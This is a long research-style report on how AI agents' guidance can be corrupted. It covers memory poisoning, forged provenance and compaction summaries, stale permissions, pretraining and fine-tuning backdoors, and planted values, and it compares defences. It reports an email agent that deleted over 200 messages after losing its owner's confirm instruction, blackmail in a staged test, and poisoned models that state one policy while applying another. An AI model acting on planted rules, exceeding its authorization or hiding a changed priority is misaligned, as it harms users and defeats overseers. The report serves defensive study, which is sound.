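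The first part also depends on the gate letting some stored text lead to action, because a gate that refused everything would be safe. In Louck's tests, a model that scored memories for malice stopped every laundering attack only when it also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest tested setting that allowed all the legitimate actions, 25.9% of the attacks succeeded.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a related limit for any checker that sees text without reliable information about who wrote it:

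$$p_L - p_A \le \text{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

Here $p_L$ is the chance that the checker permits an action using a value, such as an account number, from a legitimate record, and $p_A$ is the same chance for a forged record. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the text the checker reads differs between the two cases. It runs from 0, when legitimate and forged records are statistically identical, to 1, when they never overlap. If the distance is 0.2, a checker that permits actions based on 95% of legitimate records must also permit them for at least 75% of forged ones. If the attacker perfectly copies the format and typical values of real records, the two rates are equal, however capable the model is. The same reasoning applies to a false refund rule that reads exactly like a real one.

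Louck's own system, TMA-NM, permanently labels each entry with its origin when the entry is written. Text from the user or a trusted tool can justify a consequential action. The agent's own notes can inform such an action but not justify it, and outside text can do neither unless it gains support in one of the two permitted ways. Anything derived from outside text stays untrusted, however the agent rewrites it. Across eight models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, 47% with a MemLineage-style derivation check, and never with TMA-NM. TMA-NM also allowed every legitimate action that had the required support. However, an airline's refund policy may have only one official source, so a system like this would often need a person's approval.

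### Limiting what each entry can be used for

A web page that can't justify a payment may still be useful when someone asks about its contents. SAFE-Mem, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, therefore decides separately for each use of an entry. It divides claims into five kinds, in order of how much they bind the agent:

| Kind | What it does |
|---|---|
| Description | Reports what a source stated |
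| Attribute | Gives a fact about a person or thing |
| Preference | Guides choices made for a person |
| Rule | Applies whenever its condition is met |
| Permission | Changes what the agent may do or whom it may trust |

A claim's kind, $\kappa$, depends on its content. Its authority, $\alpha$, is the strongest kind that its source can establish, and this depends only on how the text arrived. The user's own messages can establish anything up to a permission. Web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs can establish only a description, even if their text claims to come from the user. Other people in a conversation can establish attributes, but only about themselves. The claim's effective level is the lower of the two:

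$$\lambda = \min(\kappa, \alpha)$$

Suppose a web page states that the airline refunds all voluntary cancellations. The kinds are numbered from 1 to 5. This claim is a rule, so $\kappa = 4$, but it came from a web page, so $\alpha = 1$. Its effective level is $\min(4, 1) = 1$, a description. If someone asks what the page says about refunds, a description is enough, and the agent can report the claim. If someone asks whether to refund a customer, the agent needs a rule, so the system withholds the claim. If an authorised person had told the agent the same thing directly, $\alpha$ would be 5 and the effective level would be 4, so the agent could base its decision on the claim.

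The minimum can also limit a statement whose source has authority. A user has the authority to set a preference, but a user's remark that a colleague likes window seats only describes someone else. The agent can repeat the remark but won't choose window seats for the user because of it. For any use above a description, SAFE-Mem also checks that the source has authority over the person the request concerns.

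In an example from Li and colleagues, a user named Alice asks her assistant to remember that her team buys only EU-hosted services and to summarise a review of password managers. A hidden line in the review falsely states that the team has approved one product. SAFE-Mem searches only Alice's own sentences for requests to remember something, so it stores the hosting requirement as her rule and the approval as a description. When she later asks which product to use, the model receives only her rule.

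SAFE-Mem removes ineligible claims before ranking the rest by similarity. This should also help against the suppression attacks described earlier, because a planted web page that never enters the ranking can't push a genuine rule out of the top results. However, an official policy that arrives as a document also starts as only a description, and it can't govern anything until someone with the right authority asks the system to adopt it.

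### How the defences compare

Li and colleagues tested SAFE-Mem against other defences on MPBench, the memory-poisoning benchmark. The table shows results for GPT-5.6-terra. "Recall" is the share of users' "remember this" requests that the agent later honoured. "Restraint" is the share of harmless cases in which the agent did not treat a document's suggestion as a fact about the user.

| Defence | Attack success | Recall | Restraint |
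|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 75.9% | 35.1% |
| A-MemGuard | 13.1% | 70.3% | 42.1% |
| MemLineage | 24.6% | 72.3% | 35.3% |
| TMA-NM | 2.7% | 9.6% | 94.7% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

SAFE-Mem was about as safe as TMA-NM and retained far more of what users wanted. But judging by its restraint score, it still adopted a document's suggestion about the user in about half of the harmless cases.

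SAFE-Mem's designers ran these tests, and the scoring suits SAFE-Mem better than its rivals. An attack counts as successful if the agent's answer endorses the planted memory or acts on it. MemLineage checks only sensitive actions, so its 24.6% result is weak evidence of how well it would stop a fraudulent payment. Louck likewise excludes biased answers from TMA-NM's guarantee.

To extend TMA-NM to the agent's answers, Li and colleagues had it withhold every entry derived from outside content. Most of what users asked the agent to remember arrived alongside such content, so recall under this strict version was only 9.6%. With a looser version that checked only security-relevant values, attacks on another model still succeeded 39.4% of the time. Louck found that TMA-NM blocked no legitimate actions, which is consistent with the low recall because Louck counted actions with trusted support,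 not remembered information.

With value guidance, however, answers matter too. If the airline's assistant tells a customer that voluntary cancellations are refundable, that answer may do harm before any payment is made. An owner therefore has reason to check which rules shape answers, as well as checking actions.

Li and colleagues rewrote the attacks to target SAFE-Mem's components, for example by forging the author's name or a request to remember. This raised the attack success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points on the three models they used for this test. Repeating a claim didn't help attackers much either. With five reworded copies, attacks on GPT-5.6-terra succeeded 3.1% of the time.

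They also tried showing the model ineligible claims, labeled for descriptive use only, instead of withholding them. Attack success rose from 2.6% to 6.2% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% with GPT-4o-mini. This is further evidence against relying on warning labels, especially with weaker models.

The system still depends on a model to work out what each request needs. GPT-5.6-terra agreed with human labels 94.0% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 85.3%, when judging whether a request needed more than a description. If the model wrongly decides that a question about refunds needs only a description, the web page's false rule can reach the answer.

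Li and colleagues tested SAFE-Mem on a memory shared by doctors' assistants. The agent still drafted a query for the wrong patient in 72.4% of attacks, but a final check blocked all of these queries because the patient's identifier came only from another user's entries. SAFE-Mem removed 2.0% of the memories retrieved for honest questions, while TMA-NM removed 70.4%.

### Insiders, stolen keys and false records

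All these systems rely on someone being trustworthy. An insider who is authorized to change the refund policy can sign a bad rule, and it will pass every check. A thief with that person's private key can do the same, and MemLineage assumes that keys stay secret. A log may help the owner find the change afterwards.

Requiring approval from several people or systems makes this harder. Louck tested attacks in which the attacker controlled sources that TMA-NM trusts. When two approvals were required, an attacker who controlled one source never succeeded, but one who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three approvals reduced that rate to zero. The approvals have to be independent, so TMA-NM counts two sources run by the same organisation as one. An airline could require signatures from two departments, but this would add little protection if both signers logged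 in through the same compromised system.

False records of how text arrived are a more basic problem, since both Louck's theorem and SAFE-Mem rely on those records. Xu, Xiao and colleagues measured the effect on PPMF, their own defence, which allows an action only if its least trusted source has enough authority for that type of action. With accurate records, PPMF blocked every unauthorised high-risk action. Attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time when the researchers forged 10% of the records of user approval, and 11.2% of the time when they labelled 10% of actions as less risky than they were. When 20% of the source records were missing, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81.4% of legitimate tasks.

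A provenance record can also be accurate and still mislead. For example, SAFE-Mem would probably give the user's authority to a request sent through one of the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a claim gains real authority when someone persuades a user to endorse it.

None of these records guarantees that a search will find the right rule. For a short set of essential rules, the owner can skip the search by loading a signed file every time and making the system stop if the file is missing or fails its signature check.

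### Permissions that become outdated

Stored permissions can become false even when no one attacks the store. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested this with invented but realistic company histories in which people granted, narrowed and withdrew permissions. One model updated a memory of the current permissions as new messages arrived. A second model then acted on that memory without seeing the history.

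In one case, a buyer had permission to spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from one supplier, and a manager later limited this to lunches. A purchasing record with no authority to change permissions then listed the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments. The first model added refreshments to the stored permission, so a $6,000 order for them looked authorised.

In the worst of the three fields tested, the memory wrongly showed permission for 45.4% of requests the agent should have refused. When the memory contained a false permission, the second model acted on it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the memory and changed nothing else, the model took the unauthorised action in 1 of 390 trials.

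One filter kept a permission only if every source it cited had the authority to grant it. This reduced unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also reduced legitimate actions from 93.1% to 53.2%, because the filter deleted valid permissions that cited a colleague without that authority. Many of the remaining false permissions cited the right people but misstated what those people had allowed or missed a later withdrawal.

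Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three batches of messages worked better. It cut unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3% on average without reducing legitimate ones, though the model had to read up to three times as much text. But in one small test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading messages and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it. The airline could avoid this kind of error by having its agent read the signed policy directly instead of a summary that the agent updates.

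### Authority lost when a conversation is summarised

Reading the original policy doesn't recover instructions that people gave during a conversation. These can disappear in compaction, when a summary replaces the earlier turns. Cerruti and colleagues cite a case from February 2026 in which an email agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. It then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

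Compaction can also give a model's summary the authority of a user message. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and in every one the software inserted the model's summary as a user message. Some security tools use the latest user message to determine what an agent may do, so they can treat the summary as the user's own words. In one set of tests, the user had already said whom to pay, and an outside document named a different account. Permissions based on the summary usually allowed payment to the document's account, while those based on the user's own messages never did. In October 2026, OpenAI changed Codex's built-in reviewer so that it no longer treats these summaries as the user's words.

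Fei and colleagues propose giving the agent the summary but giving the tool that sets permissions only the user's original messages. The software adds an authentication tag to each message when it arrives. After compaction, it checks every tag to catch forged messages, the order to catch replayed ones, and the total number to catch omissions, such as a missing later cancellation. If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions. In 40 attacked sessions, no attacker's action succeeded while the agent was reading the summary.

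Recording each message's origin, as Louck proposes, wouldn't catch a replayed or missing message, because every message that remains is genuine. It also wouldn't catch an attacker who tampers with a policy store, who might restore last year's refund rule or remove this year's exception. The owner would need to sign each rule and also the whole current set, with a version number.

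## Is guidance trained into weights harder to corrupt?

If the airline trained its refund policy into the model, an attacker would have no stored rule to replace or roll back. An outsider would have to influence the training, and in the two main experiments on planted values, most of the effect was gone by the end of ordinary training. Someone who can change the last stages of training has a much better chance of succeeding. In one test, 164 contrary examples reversed a priority that a model had learned from 190 million tokens of text. Corruption in the weights is also harder to find than a changed line in a file, because nobody can read the weights as rules.

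### How a document gets into the weights

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) calls itself the final authority on the company's vision for Claude and says Anthropic expects to revise it in important ways. The company uses it to create training data and rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

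*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in more detail. Anthropic first trains the model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, all written by language models. It then fine-tunes the model on conversations that show good answers to hard questions, and finally uses reinforcement learning in varied situations. In one experiment, training on the documents and stories cut how often a model resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario from 65% to 19%. The improvements from this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning.

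For one set of conversations, a Claude model drafted each answer and then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution in its context, much as a RAG system answers using a stored document. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests instead of about 1%. If someone had altered the constitution beforehand, the rewriting would probably have copied the change into thousands of training examples.

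OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason through written safety specifications before it answers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that such methods help but aren't a complete solution, since a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

### Who could corrupt the training

Most of the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, but Souly, Rando and colleagues point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that developers often get it from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Few researchers have studied how practical that would be. Attackers can also corrupt feedback. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which Rando and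 Tramèr planted a hidden behaviour through the human preference data used in RLHF.

After release, someone can fine-tune the model again or replace its weights file. The people who write the specification can change what the model learns in all the later stages without editing any training data.

### The 250-document result

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data at random. The documents taught a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, the behaviour was writing gibberish.

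At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this gave them no protection. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, and the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the poisoned share of its training data was:

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20 \times 13{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

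Souly and colleagues measured the effect using perplexity, which is high when text is hard for a language model to predict. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack, and the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents ended training with rises of more than 200.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The result also held for GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

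The pretraining attack made the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger, which is sabotage rather than a change to its guidance. The attack doesn't change how the model treats refund requests without the trigger, and nothing in the experiment suggests that 250 documents could make a model care less about customers. The fine-tuning result is closer to tampering with guidance because the attack switched off a trained safety rule, but again only when the trigger was present. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

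### Getting text into the training data

An outsider also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment left on a web page would end up there. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that developers use to remove poor text:

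$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the data would have to try about 190,000 pages. The estimate relies on one publicly released set of filters, and real websites may block automated comments.

Text-quality filters don't seem to recognise poisoning. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that published poisoning attacks pass them about as often as clean text does. It also found that one page from Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in a maze of junk pages, had passed through all of FineWeb's processing and into the released training dataset.

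### Whether the effect lasts

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested what Souly and colleagues had left open. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The attacker could only add text to the pretraining data.

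The backdoor survived. When the trigger was an ordinary string that could appear in the victim's own files, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts. The rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to get into the agent's input. Both rates rose with model size, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on tests of general ability.

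However, 0.1% of this data is roughly half a million documents. In a single training run with the weaker trigger, 2,500 documents produced a backdoor that worked on only 1.4% of prompts. The 250-document result therefore may not hold for a more complicated behaviour that has to last through later training. Hu and colleagues also planted a fixed command, and they consider it an open question whether an attacker could plant anything more flexible as durably.

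Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data to plant something closer to a value, a general preference for one company over its rival. Before instruction tuning, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Clean instruction tuning shrank that gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6, though the smallest model kept more of the effect.

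These two studies found opposite effects of model size, but they used different models, so it's hard to say why. Perhaps clean training does little to correct a backdoor because it rarely includes the trigger, while it directly changes the ordinary answers that a general preference affects.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied broader dispositions by training models with 6.9 billion parameters and asking them to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in situations involving deception, power or avoiding shutdown. An ordinary model chose the unsafe action 45% of the time. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the training tokens, raised this to 51%, while adding the same amount about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. The documents about well-behaved AIs still reduced unsafe choices on questions for which the researchers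 had written no documents, but those about badly behaved AIs had no effect there.

In the main test, the harmful shift didn't last through standard post-training either, and the model trained on documents about bad AIs then chose unsafe actions less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues found other ways of adding such documents that had a lasting harmful effect, though. But 1% of this data is about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly 13,000 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. It would be very hard for an outsider to plant that much, although the web already contains a lot of writing about dangerous AI that nobody planted. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered the rate of unsafe choices from 45% to 31%.

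### A few contrary examples late in training

Fine-tuning requires much less text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a trading system in which an AI dispatcher assigns ships to routes. The dispatcher can follow a charter of rules or choose whatever makes the most money. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers that follow the charter.

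They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. In later tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that put profit ahead of the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

This is the closest training equivalent to replacing one of the airline's rules. It would also be hard to notice, because the altered model could still explain the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. If an auditor asked about refunds, such a model might state the correct policy while applying a different one.

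Only the 164 examples favoured one motive over the other, as the remaining 98% fitted both. The effect of fine-tuning would probably be harder to overturn if the data included many clear examples of following the charter. The researchers also used a fictional task and a lighter training process than a large AI company would. Although they weren't simulating an attacker, a contractor or employee who supplies fine-tuning examples would have the access needed to tamper in this way.

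### When harmless fine-tuning weakens safety

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training when the user doesn't intend it to, as Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 and researchers have continued to find in newer models. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons for a model on two sets of about 18,000 documents, one based on Claude's constitution and the other on a handbook about careful work that said nothing about values. The constitution add-on helped the model resist jailbreaks. The handbook add-on, intended as a neutral comparison, made the model more vulnerable to them and much less likely to refuse requests. An airline that fine-tuned a model on its booking manual might weaken the model's safety training in the same way.

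Some training methods make this less likely. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), Zhao, Jiang and colleagues teach safety between pretraining and fine-tuning, using the same kind of reasoning for harmful requests as for ordinary tasks. For Qwen3-8B, this cut the average attack success rate from 25.4% to 4.9% and improved general performance. The models kept most of their safety when later training contained only general tasks, and did better than models trained with the other methods compared.

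Stronger initial safety training protects a model when later training omits safety, but it may not protect against an attacker. In Zhao and colleagues' main tests, the later training merely left safety out, whereas Baines and colleagues added examples that contradicted what the model had learned. An attacker who controls the fine-tuning data could do the same to a model with stronger initial safety training, and Zhao and colleagues' main tests don't show whether it would hold up.

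### Open and closed weights

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and other people use the model through a service. An outsider can't change the weights without breaking into the company, but can still try to influence the training data. A customer may also be able to fine-tune a private version, as Souly and colleagues did with GPT-3.5-turbo, but that doesn't change the version other customers use.

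Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it, and the original developer can't stop them. Retraining changes only that person's copy, so an attacker has to persuade other people to use it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists several forms such a copy could take, including a compressed version of the model, a merger of two models and a small add-on. The risk for users of open weights therefore depends heavily on where the file came from.

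### What a signature on a model shows

Model signing helps with this last problem. It works like the signature on a refund rule, except that the developer signs the hashes of the weight files. If someone swaps or alters a file after it is signed, the signature check fails.

A valid signature doesn't show that the training was clean. If poisoned documents got into the pretraining data without the developer's knowledge, the developer would sign the resulting model in good faith, and the signature would be valid. The original signature also doesn't cover a fine-tuned copy, because the copy's files are different. The person who made the copy can sign it, but users learn from that signature only who vouches for the copy. Users of a closed model never receive the files and have to rely on the company's own checks. They could learn more from a signed record of the training data and each training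 step, as long as the people who kept the record were honest and knew what was in the data.

A signature on the weights also doesn't cover the rest of the system. Matsuoka describes a hidden behaviour as a rule that makes the system act harmfully when a trigger is present and normally when it isn't. The rule can come from poisoned weights, a planted memory, a retrieved document or the software that runs the agent, and the resulting actions may look identical. An agent with genuine weights can therefore still follow a rule planted in its memory.

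### How the two designs compare

No experiment has tested planting the same rule in both a guidance store and a model's weights. The table combines separate measurements with reasoning about how the systems work.

| | Retrieved guidance | Guidance in weights | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Write access, or content that the system saves or retrieves | Influence over training data or feedback, or control of the file | Reasoning, since most experiments start with access |
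| Smallest successful attack described here | One planted text or rule | 250 documents for a gibberish backdoor, or 164 fine-tuning examples for a changed priority | Measured, but for different outcomes |
| Delay | Often none after the text is in place | Until the developer trains and releases a new model, unless the attacker replaces the file | Mostly reasoning |
| Users affected | Everyone who shares the store or installs the same file | Everyone who uses the model or products built on it | Reasoning |
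| Chance of notice | Better if someone reads the store or checks its history | Worse, since nobody can read the rule directly | Partly measured |

The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's access as well as the amount of text shown in the table. An outsider may be unable to plant even one rule if three trusted employees control the store, while a contractor who already supplies thousands of examples may find it easy to add 164. Comparing attack success rates wouldn't show which kind of guidance is harder to corrupt either, because the studies measured different outcomes. A retrieval experiment typically counts false answers to chosen questions, whereas Souly and colleagues measured gibberish, and Baines and colleagues measured choices between rules and profit.

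The difference in how soon tampering takes effect is clearer. The change to Grok's prompt affected its public answers within hours. Someone who posts poisoned text on the web has to wait for a developer to collect it, train on it and release the model, and can't be sure that any of this will happen. Someone who controls the fine-tuning data has a shorter wait, and someone who replaces a model file on a server may not have to wait at all.

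A poisoned base model could affect every company that builds on it, probably the largest reach of any attack considered here. But corrupted retrieved guidance can also spread widely. AIR claimed to have reached about 26,000 agents with one skill, and a single edit to Grok's prompt affected a whole public service. Damage from tampering with one airline's policy store would normally be limited to that airline and its customers.

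The evidence suggests that tampering is easier to notice in retrieved guidance, but only if the owner checks it. Hu and colleagues' tests of general ability gave no sign of a backdoor, and neither did Baines and colleagues' conversations about the charter. Behavioural tests that include the right cases can reveal a changed priority whether the guidance is retrieved or trained into weights. If the guidance is kept in a store, the owner can also compare its text with an approved copy, although this won't reveal tampering with the index or a linked page.

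### The document is a target in both designs

Even when guidance is trained into the weights, the document it came from still needs protection. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed how much that document can matter. They wrote two specifications that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one by a concern for affordability and the other by a liking for American things. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

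The first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Someone who reviewed only the fine-tuning conversations would have found no difference between the two copies. An attacker who could rewrite the reasons in a specification might therefore change a model's values without touching the examples of good behaviour. Li and colleagues were testing a training method, however, and didn't study such an attack.

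OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their guidance documents, which makes an unexplained change easier to spot. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from several departments approve the final version. But outsiders can't check that the published text matches what OpenAI used in training, or see everything else that went into the training. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* criticizes Anthropic on similar grounds, because its constitution says little about how it is used in training or where the company's more specific guidelines come from.

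Training at least gives reviewers some time. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and training can lag behind changes to the text. If someone slipped a bad clause into a specification, colleagues might catch it before any model learned it. The same clause in a document a model reads at every request could take effect immediately.

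## Which holds up better in use, and which is easier to repair?

Guidance also has to keep its effect through long and difficult conversations. In tests on small models, guidance trained into weights kept its effect better than guidance in the prompt. Guidance stored as text is easier to repair, because people can read it and restore an earlier version. Repairs can still fail. Agents that cleaned up their own memories often lost information their users needed, and correcting an agent in conversation left the bad entry in place.

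### Prompts and adapters compared

Lowet and Kurzeja compared the two designs using guidance that nobody had altered. Their trained version was an adapter, the kind of small add-on described in the last section. They kept each large weight matrix $W$ fixed and learned two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product adjusts it:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls the adapter's strength. The main tests used 1, and 0 would switch the adapter off. Subtracting the adapter trained on the careful-work handbook from the one trained on Claude's constitution gave a "difference adapter". This should keep the constitution's content and remove what the model learned from the documents' style.

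In the prompted version, the system prompt contained the constitution, cut to about 4,900 words. The table shows results for the main model, Qwen3.5-4B, calculated from the changes Lowet and Kurzeja report. The adapter figures are averages over three training runs.

| Measure | No added guidance | Constitution in the prompt | Constitution adapter | Difference adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message attacks that succeeded | 35% | 12% | 3% | 4% |
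| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 97% | 95% | 83% | 67% |
| Leaks in an email-agent test | 39% | 21% | 2% | 3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 13% | 22% | 24% |
| Coding tasks passed | 46% | 45% | 21% | 25% |

The single-message attacks disguise a harmful request in a fixed way, while in the multi-turn attacks another model steers the conversation towards the harmful request over many messages. The prompt provided much of the protection that the adapters did against single-message attacks, but almost none of it against multi-turn attacks. Even with the difference adapter, two-thirds of the multi-turn attacks succeeded.

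The adapters had large side effects. The difference adapter nearly halved the number of coding tasks the model passed, and the model refused about a quarter of harmless requests chosen because they sound alarming. The refusal rate ranged from about 12% to 40% across training runs. A related method, which adjusts the model's internal activity instead of its weights, blocked about as many multi-turn attacks and left the coding score at 38%, so some of the drop in coding performance may be avoidable.

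Three other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, showed broadly similar but smaller and more variable effects. Lowet and Kurzeja didn't compare adapters with full training on a constitution, which is closer to what Anthropic does. They also didn't test an attacker who could study the adapter itself.

### Why distance from the request matters

Lowet and Kurzeja suspected that the prompt did well against single-message attacks because it came just before them. To test this, they inserted up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the prompt and the attack. The prompt's benefit shrank as the gap grew, until the prompted model resisted fewer attacks than the unprompted model did with the same padding. The adapters, which act on every token, kept their effect.

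The test used only one of the four single-message attack types, because padding alone changed the results for the others too much. Earlier research found that models pay less attention to the system prompt as a conversation gets longer. This could explain why the benefit faded, but not why the prompt ended up making things worse.

These were fixed prompts rather than retrieved rules. A file such as SOUL.md is fairly similar to them. A system that searches its store for each request can instead put the rule next to the request, as Han and colleagues' system does. The email-agent test gives some support for doing this. The constitution prompt roughly halved the leaks in that test, and Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that such prompts may work when they are close to the relevant context.

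Retrieval might help less against multi-turn attacks. If each message looks harmless, a similarity search may never fetch the rule against what the conversation is leading to. None of these studies compared retrieval with adapters on the same attacks.

### Training a model to apply the principles it receives

Developers can also train a model to make better use of whatever guidance is in its context. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to draft, check and rewrite within a single response, following the steps of their earlier Reflect method.

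The training has two phases. In the first, the model learns the format from worked examples, each with 8 to 15 principles drawn at random from a pool of 125. Most of the text in these examples comes from a larger model. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its revision follows the principles better than its draft did. It also penalises drafts that are worse than the original model's answers, so the model can't earn rewards by writing bad drafts and then fixing them. Because the principles keep changing, the model has to learn how to apply principles in general.

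Bell and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on principles that were not in the training pool. A judge model chose which of two answers followed the principles better, with ties counting as half a win. Reflect-Reasoning won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with the untrained model given the same principles in its system prompt, and 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons with a version of the original Reflect method.

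People mostly agreed with the judge. In a check with 162 annotators, the human majority preferred Reflect-Reasoning in 85% of comparisons, and the judge chose it in 91%. The judge was less reliable when Reflect-Reasoning was compared with Reflect, where the results were closer. On the new general principles, it matched the human majority in only 61% of those comparisons, though the majority still preferred Reflect-Reasoning in about three-quarters of them.

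A win rate shows which of two answers is better, but both could be wrong. Many of the principles are also broad, such as being friendly or presenting information accessibly, so doing well on them is weak evidence that a model would correctly apply a refund rule with three exceptions. Results were worse in law, the domain with the longest list of principles. With all 53 legal principles in the context, three of the four models tested won only about half of their comparisons with simple prompting. Bell and colleagues doubted their judge's reliability in law and left the legal results out of their main findings.

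Responses also became longer. Reflect-Reasoning used about 2,150 tokens per request, including the prompt, compared with about 960 for simple prompting and 3,490 for Reflect.

### Does it also follow corrupted principles better?

Reflect-Reasoning rewards a model for following whatever principles it receives, regardless of who wrote them, so the training could also make a planted principle more effective.

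Bell and colleagues tested this on a single 8-billion-parameter model, using a constitution with open instructions to be harmful, deceptive and unsafe. The trained model complied with a harmful request in 1 of 487 responses, and the untrained model in 2 of 492. On HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests used earlier to test Membrane, attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time against the trained model and 3.1% against the untrained one.

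Both models had a higher rate on HarmBench, 7.5%, with no constitution. The harmful constitution seems to have worked as a warning, perhaps because its wording was so blatant.

A second test used principles that instructed the model to rely on stereotypes. Some questions gave too little information to identify the right person, so the correct answer was "unknown". The untrained model largely followed the bad principles and answered only 4.5% of these questions correctly, while the trained model got 98.2% right. On questions that did contain the answer, however, the trained model's accuracy was only 10.8%, compared with 89.4% for the untrained model. With principles *against* stereotyping, its accuracy on these questions was even lower, at 5.4%. The trained model answered "unknown" almost regardless of its principles, so the test doesn't show that it could tell good principles from bad ones.

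Bell and colleagues didn't test a subtle change, such as a refund rule that is slightly too generous. Such a rule looks much more like the ordinary principles in their main experiment, which the trained models followed better than the untrained ones did. Until someone tests it, it is safest to assume that this kind of training would also make models better at following a plausible planted rule.

### Finding and undoing a change

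If someone changes the airline's refund rule in a text store, the owner can compare the store with an approved copy, find the altered line and restore it, and the fix can take effect with the next customer.

A complete repair can take more than restoring the line. If the system keeps an index, the owner has to rebuild it from the restored text. Summaries or notes that an agent wrote while the false rule was in force may still contain it. Sessions that are already running can still have the tampered text in their context. With HERMES, for example, a correction reaches the model only in the next session.

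The owner should also test the restored guidance, since even genuine text can have side effects. *MedConstBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical ethics, includes a rule for choosing a constitution that could serve as a model for such a test. It scores a model $m$ on each ethical principle $P$, first with no constitution ($C_0$) and then with each candidate constitution $c$. A candidate is acceptable only if:

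$$\text{Score}_P(m, c) - \text{Score}_P(m, C_0) \ge -0.1 \quad \text{for every } P$$

The developer picks the acceptable candidate that scores highest on whichever principle matters most. If no candidate is acceptable, the model runs without a constitution. The airline could run a similar check after every edit and compare the results with those of the last approved version. The check would reveal a false refund rule only if the test cases included the cancellations that rule affects.

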